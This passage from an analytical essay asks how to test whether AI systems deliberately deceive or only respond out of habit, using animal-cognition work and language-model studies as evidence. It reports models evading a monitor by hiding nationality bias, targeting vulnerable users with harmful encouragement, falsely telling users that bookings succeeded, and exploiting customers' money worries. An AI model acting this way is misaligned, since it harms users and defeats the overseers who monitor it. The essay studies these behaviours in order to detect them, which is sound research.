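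Trained systems raise the same doubt. If a developer trains a language model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, the model is probably just responding to the name, without trying to get Alice to believe anything in particular. Another of Smith and colleagues' examples is harder to judge. Researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have worked out how to hide what it was doing, or it may just have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect the reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they think further investigation would be needed to tell.

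### Three tests

A system with a fixed response and a system that tracks its target may behave identically in the situations that shaped them, so a test to tell them apart has to use other situations.

One test is to change what the target can know while keeping the familiar cues the same. Suppose a shopping assistant has learned to tell customers that every phone supports 5G. A customer asks the usual question about a phone that doesn't, but has already mentioned having its specification sheet open. An assistant with a fixed response will make its usual claim. One that tracks what customers believe will expect this customer to catch the lie, so it will tell the truth or switch to a claim that the sheet can't disprove. The test only works if the assistant can find out about the sheet, since otherwise even an assistant that tracks beliefs would have no reason to change its answer.

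Researchers can also test the system on a target whose weakness played no part in the system's history. An invented weakness is best, since a language model has read about most of the real ones. Suppose a customer tells the assistant that she buys anything lighthouse keepers recommend. A system with a fixed response will ignore the remark, but one that tracks its target and is trying to make the sale can use it, even though no earlier customer rewarded it for mentioning lighthouses. If the assistant ignores the remark, the result is harder to interpret, because it may have understood the weakness but not aimed to exploit it.

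The most direct test is to alter the internal state that seems to track the target. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity in the assistant's network that appears only when customers are doubtful. They can impose this pattern while the customer's words remain trusting. If the assistant is tracking doubt, it should then act as though the customer had become doubtful, perhaps by offering more evidence, whereas a fixed response should stay the same.

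The pattern might only trigger a particular sentence, so the researchers should also vary the assistant's aim. An assistant trying to correct a customer's mistake should use the same information about doubt to explain the truth more fully. This tests whether the assistant meets Thormann's requirement that belief-like and desire-like states combine flexibly.

Researchers often look for such states with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the system uses it, so the test has to change the state as well as read it. Failing to find a state proves little. Smith and colleagues point out that a chess program may regularly play a certain kind of attack without any internal feature that represents it, because its search produces each move separately.

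### When one explanation covers many cases

A sceptic can object that a remark about a specification sheet is only another cue, and ask how any test could separate tracking a mind from responding to cues. Nobody observes a belief directly, so any evidence about a target's mind must come from what the target says or does, or from its circumstances.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) proposes that we should explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when this unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so a single mechanism covers all the facts and we don't need to mention a desire for food. Another animal runs, climbs, swims or kills, depending on what it smells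 or hears. These episodes share neither a stimulus nor a movement, but they belong together because in each the animal does something likely to get it food, given how the situation appears.

The condition also helps settle what an animal wants. A monkey that gives an alarm call might want its companions to believe that a leopard is near, or it might only want them to climb a tree. If its calls only ever get them to climb trees, the simpler desire is enough to explain the calls. But the companions might respond to news of a leopard in several ways, climbing in one place and hiding in another. If the monkey calls whenever any of these responses would suit it, the calls have only one thing in common, which is that they get its companions to act in ways appropriate to a nearby leopard. Bennett thinks this is the closest we can get, without language, to showing that the monkey wants them to believe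 something.

To answer the sceptic, we can repeat the tests with cues that differ as much as possible. An assistant that changes its story when a customer mentions a specification sheet may have learned something about specification sheets. If it also changes its story for a customer who used to design phones, and for one whose sister owns the same model, its behaviour is best summarised as a response to what the customer is in a position to know.

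Bennett adds that the pattern must be more than a coincidence, or it would give us no reason to predict the next case. Evolution or learning can supply that reason. For example, if an animal inherited many different mechanisms because they got its ancestors food, we have grounds to expect the pattern to continue, even though the pattern itself is a fact about how the animal behaves now.

### What plovers do when nobody follows

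Ristau began testing the broken-wing display of piping plovers after hearing Dennett remark at a workshop that such birds were simply performing innate responses. Many biologists thought the display was a kind of convulsion that arose from conflicting urges to flee and to attack, and sent the bird in random directions. In her tests on an island off Virginia, a person walked near the plovers' eggs or chicks, sometimes following a displaying bird and sometimes ignoring it.

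In 44 of 45 cases, an intruder who followed the bird to where it stopped displaying would have ended up farther from the nest or young. The birds often moved before displaying. In all 13 cases where they flew to the new position, they landed closer to the intruder, and in 11 of those they also landed closer to the centre of the intruder's field of view.

A bird's next move depended on whether the intruder followed it. In the five cases where the person did, the bird never came back towards them. In the 31 cases where the person did not, the bird stopped and approached again 17 times, and continued or intensified its display 9 times. In most of the remaining five, it flew to its chicks. The birds also looked back over their shoulders at the intruder while they displayed. Killdeer, a closely related species, rarely perform for cows, which may tread on eggs but don't eat them. They may instead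 lunge at a cow's face, which makes it swerve.

By Bennett's condition, there is a good case that a plover wants to lead intruders away. Flying to a better position, dragging a wing harder and coming back for another try are quite different movements, united by their tendency to draw the intruder off. A bird with only an urge to dance would have carried on whatever the intruder did.

These experiments do not show that the plover represents what the intruder believes, because it could do all this by watching where the intruder goes. The false belief that the bird is hurt helps the plover only by making the intruder follow, so the experiments cannot distinguish wanting the intruder to hold that belief from wanting the intruder to move. When an intruder ignored the display, the bird often walked or flew back normally, which an injured bird could not have done. This counts against the plover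 wanting the intruder to believe it is hurt. Ristau found the behavior perplexing when looking back on the experiments in 2025.

Two other experiments tested what plovers notice about people. In the first, two people in different clothes walked past a nest at a distance. One of them then walked up to the nest and hovered over it, usually about twice. Afterwards the plovers were more agitated when that person walked past than when the other did. The birds learned impressively fast, but a conditioned fear of one person would explain the result, and Ristau allows that they may have no concept of danger. In the second experiment, one person looked towards the dunes where the nest lay and the other looked out to sea. The birds stayed off their nests longer when the person faced the dunes. They may have been responding to the person's attention or just to which way the person's head and body faced.

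In a 2025 reassessment, Ristau still concludes that plovers want to lead intruders away and suggests, more tentatively, that a plover may have a thought like "The intruder thinks my wing is broken". The evidence for the desire is much better than for the thought. Stieg (2011), in *The Intentionality of Plover Cognitive States*, argues that plovers' flexible behaviour justifies crediting them with mental states, whether we regard such states as useful tools for prediction or as real features of the animal. But a bird can have beliefs about foxes without having any about what foxes believe. Plovers seem to have a modest sensitivity in action to where an intruder is and perhaps to what it can see.

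### Users who like red

Language models can also learn to treat different targets differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3, a small model made by Meta, on feedback from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as smoking or gambling. Susceptible users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in, and the others did not. The chatbot could read notes that described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the therapist and the others as independent. In each round, training reinforced the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and discouraged the worst-rated sixteenth.

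Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and still gave everyone else appropriate advice. In the same setting, a trained model told a pharmacist with a gambling habit that her plan to take medicine from work and sell it was clever. This targeting made the problem hard to detect, and the model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

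A further experiment makes it doubtful that the model had learned to recognise gullible people. The researchers made favourite colour the only difference between the two groups, so that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and it did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. Liking red is not evidence of a weak will, but it happened to predict good ratings, and the model picked up on that cue, much as a bird learns that bands predict a sting. A direct test would be to introduce a strong-minded user who likes red. A model that relies on the colour would encourage that user too, and get a bad rating for it.

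The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have slowed the learning by making the model more careful. If so, earlier training had already taught the model something about gullible people, and this at first protected them.

In another version, both kinds of users opened with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others. The two groups were equally common, so nearly four-fifths of the harmful conversations were with users who would reward the behaviour. This is closer to tracking, because the model had to use information that emerged during the conversation. Still, an eager tone in a user's second message could work in the same way as the colour red.

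Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally has no information about the particular evaluator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general. This is usually the case with hired evaluators, like those in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. When users rate the answers instead, the person who supplies the reward is also the person in the conversation, so training can favour policies that adapt to individuals.

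Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the notes, and it often showed a willingness to manipulate people for their own good. This may not be direct evidence of an aim, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer. The researchers draw no firm conclusion from it.

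### Customers who differ by one sentence

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, compared customers whose messages differed in a single sentence. One customer might say that money was extremely tight, for example, and another that it was not an issue. The researchers gave 15 language models 540 everyday decisions, each with two options. They recorded which option a model recommended when left to itself, then secretly instructed it to get the customer to choose the other. Finally, they counted the replies that used what the customer had disclosed as a reason or as pressure to accept. Their measure of targeting is

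(rise in such replies to vulnerable customers) − (rise in such replies to matched customers)

where each rise is the change from having no secret goal to having one. If the goal raised the rate from 2 to 20 per cent with customers short of money and from 2 to 10 per cent with comfortable ones, the targeting effect would be 10 percentage points.

Fourteen of the models pursued the secret goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do so. Among the nine models whose parameters are public, an openly stated instruction produced a targeting effect of 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 for money worries. One model had recommended a $420 refund over a $150 voucher in all 20 trials, but when instructed to promote the voucher, it told a customer to take the voucher because money was tight.

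The models also varied their tactics. They usually answered distress by promising relief, and money worries by presenting the cost as a saving or an investment. When customers had nobody to talk to, the models often offered to be someone they could rely on. These replies have little in common except that each uses the customer's situation to serve the same goal, which is the kind of unity Bennett asks for. The goal came from the prompt, so the replies were not just a habit, built up by ratings, of promoting one product. But sales talk in the training text could have supplied a ready-made line for each of these weaknesses. An invented weakness would better test whether the models could work out a tactic themselves.

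Models used a customer's lack of knowledge slightly less than they used the matched customer's claim to be well informed, which looks odd for a system that tracks weakness. Perhaps they flattered the customers who claimed expertise. Jiang and colleagues also counted only replies that used the disclosure itself, so they would have missed a model that exploited a customer's ignorance without mentioning it, by saying something false that the customer could not check. Not every model that can adapt to customers exploits them. GPT-5.4-mini used money worries less than it used their absence, and GPT-6.1 Sol hardly ever pursued the secret goal.

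An experiment in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) comes closer to holding the cues fixed while changing what a false belief could achieve. Taylor and Bergen tested 18 models, now several generations old, in a game where each player chooses A or B and one player's gain is the other's loss. In the basic version, the model chose and sent the other player a message before that player chose. In the altered version, the other player had already chosen, so a lie could gain nothing. Eleven of the models misstated their choice significantly more often in the basic version.

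A fixed habit of lying would have produced about the same rate in both cases. These models adjusted to whether a lie could still be useful, even though nobody told them to lie. They could have done this without representing the other player's belief, if they had learned that messages are useful before a choice and useless after it. Taylor and Bergen say their results do not bear on whether the models intended anything.

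### What a language model believes

Beliefs are easier to infer from behavior in animals than in language models, because animals' goals are better known. Smith and colleagues observe that animals mostly want to feed, flee, fight and mate. An observer who knows what an animal wants and sees what it does can often infer what it believes. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, and many combinations of the two would explain the same reply.

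Role-play makes it harder to tell whether a model is trying to deceive. In one honesty test, the prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and that there has been an incident nobody else knows about. The president then asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own stiff posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. If it took the exchange for fiction, it was no more trying to deceive anyone than an actor is. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who had most likely written prompts like these, it often named an AI safety researcher.

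A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think it more likely that the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its own identity than that Gemini was stubbornly lying. They did not see the same effect when they told it to pretend to be Qwen. If a model gives one answer when asked for the truth and contradicts it in another conversation, the experimenter may therefore be seeing a difference in belief rather than a lie.

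People's actions often reveal their beliefs. Someone who says that a bridge is safe but takes the long way round probably doesn't believe it. With a chatbot that only produces text, we can only compare one statement with another, and we have no independent way of choosing between them. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as talk, because an agent's actions can conflict with what it says.

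Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, give a way to infer beliefs from behaviour. On their definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false.

In their example, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it can defend its position or retreat. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army but cannot see how strong this one is. The army gets 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack, plus 1 point for doing what suits its strength, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. Suppose the enemy attacks only if the army retreats. A weak army then gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for defending, so it defends, and the enemy doesn't attack. The enemy would do the same if it knew the army was strong,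 but would attack if it knew the army was weak. By the definition, the enemy therefore believes that the army is strong, which is false when the army is weak.

Ward and colleagues conclude that the weak army deceives the enemy, because it defends to prevent an attack and does not believe that it is strong. But their only evidence that it lacks this belief is that it would defend whether it was strong or weak. By the same reasoning, a strong army that always defends does not believe that it is strong, even though it can see that it is. The definition can be used to identify only beliefs that affect behaviour, and Ward and colleagues accept that behaviour may not reveal what an agent believes or intends.

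Their account of intention also relies on a counterfactual. The army intends to influence the enemy because it would have acted differently if the enemy was never going to attack. This could mean that the same army would have noticed and changed its plan, or that whatever process produced the plan would have produced a different one. The grasping robot passes only on the second reading. Training with an evaluator who could see the gap between hand and object would have produced a different habit, but as far as anyone has shown, the finished robot would keep making false grasps in front of any evaluator. So the counterfactual tests for sensitivity in action only if we hold the finished policy fixed, and for sensitivity in selection if we let training run again.

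### Two limits of the tests

Further training can make a system track a target it did not track before, so a test result may not last. Suppose the two-action robot gets a new input, a lamp that lights up whenever the evaluator's second camera is on. The policy now has one parameter for attempts with the lamp on and another for attempts with it off, and each training step includes one attempt of each kind. With the same ratings as before, the robot starts by making the false grasp half the time in both conditions. After 33 steps, it does so about 90 per cent of the time when the lamp is off and 10 per cent when it is on.

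Tests before and after training would show that training had made the robot's behaviour depend on what its evaluator could see, though only through the lamp. If the lamp failed while the second camera was on, the robot would make false grasps in full view. However, if training involved many kinds of evaluator and many unreliable cues, it might favour a policy that combined the cues into an estimate of what the evaluator could see.

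Training can also replace one trick with another. In a second setting, Williams and colleagues trained a booking assistant whose bookings always failed, and it learned to tell users that the bookings had succeeded. When they filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. Developers therefore need to repeat the tests on copies of a system saved at different stages of training, and look for tricks besides the one they already know about.

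The other limit is that a large enough table of stored responses, like the one Block imagined, would pass any behavioural test. Bennett accepts that evolution could in theory produce an animal like this, whose perfectly rigid links between stimuli and movements still got it food in many different ways, but he would bet that none exist.

Nobody could build a table that size, but Smith and colleagues note that real systems might still rely on stored responses to some degree.

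A pure lookup table has no internal state about its target, so trying to alter such a state would reveal that it is only a table. It would therefore not be a strategic deceiver on Thormann's definition, though it would still be a believer on Dennett's principles.
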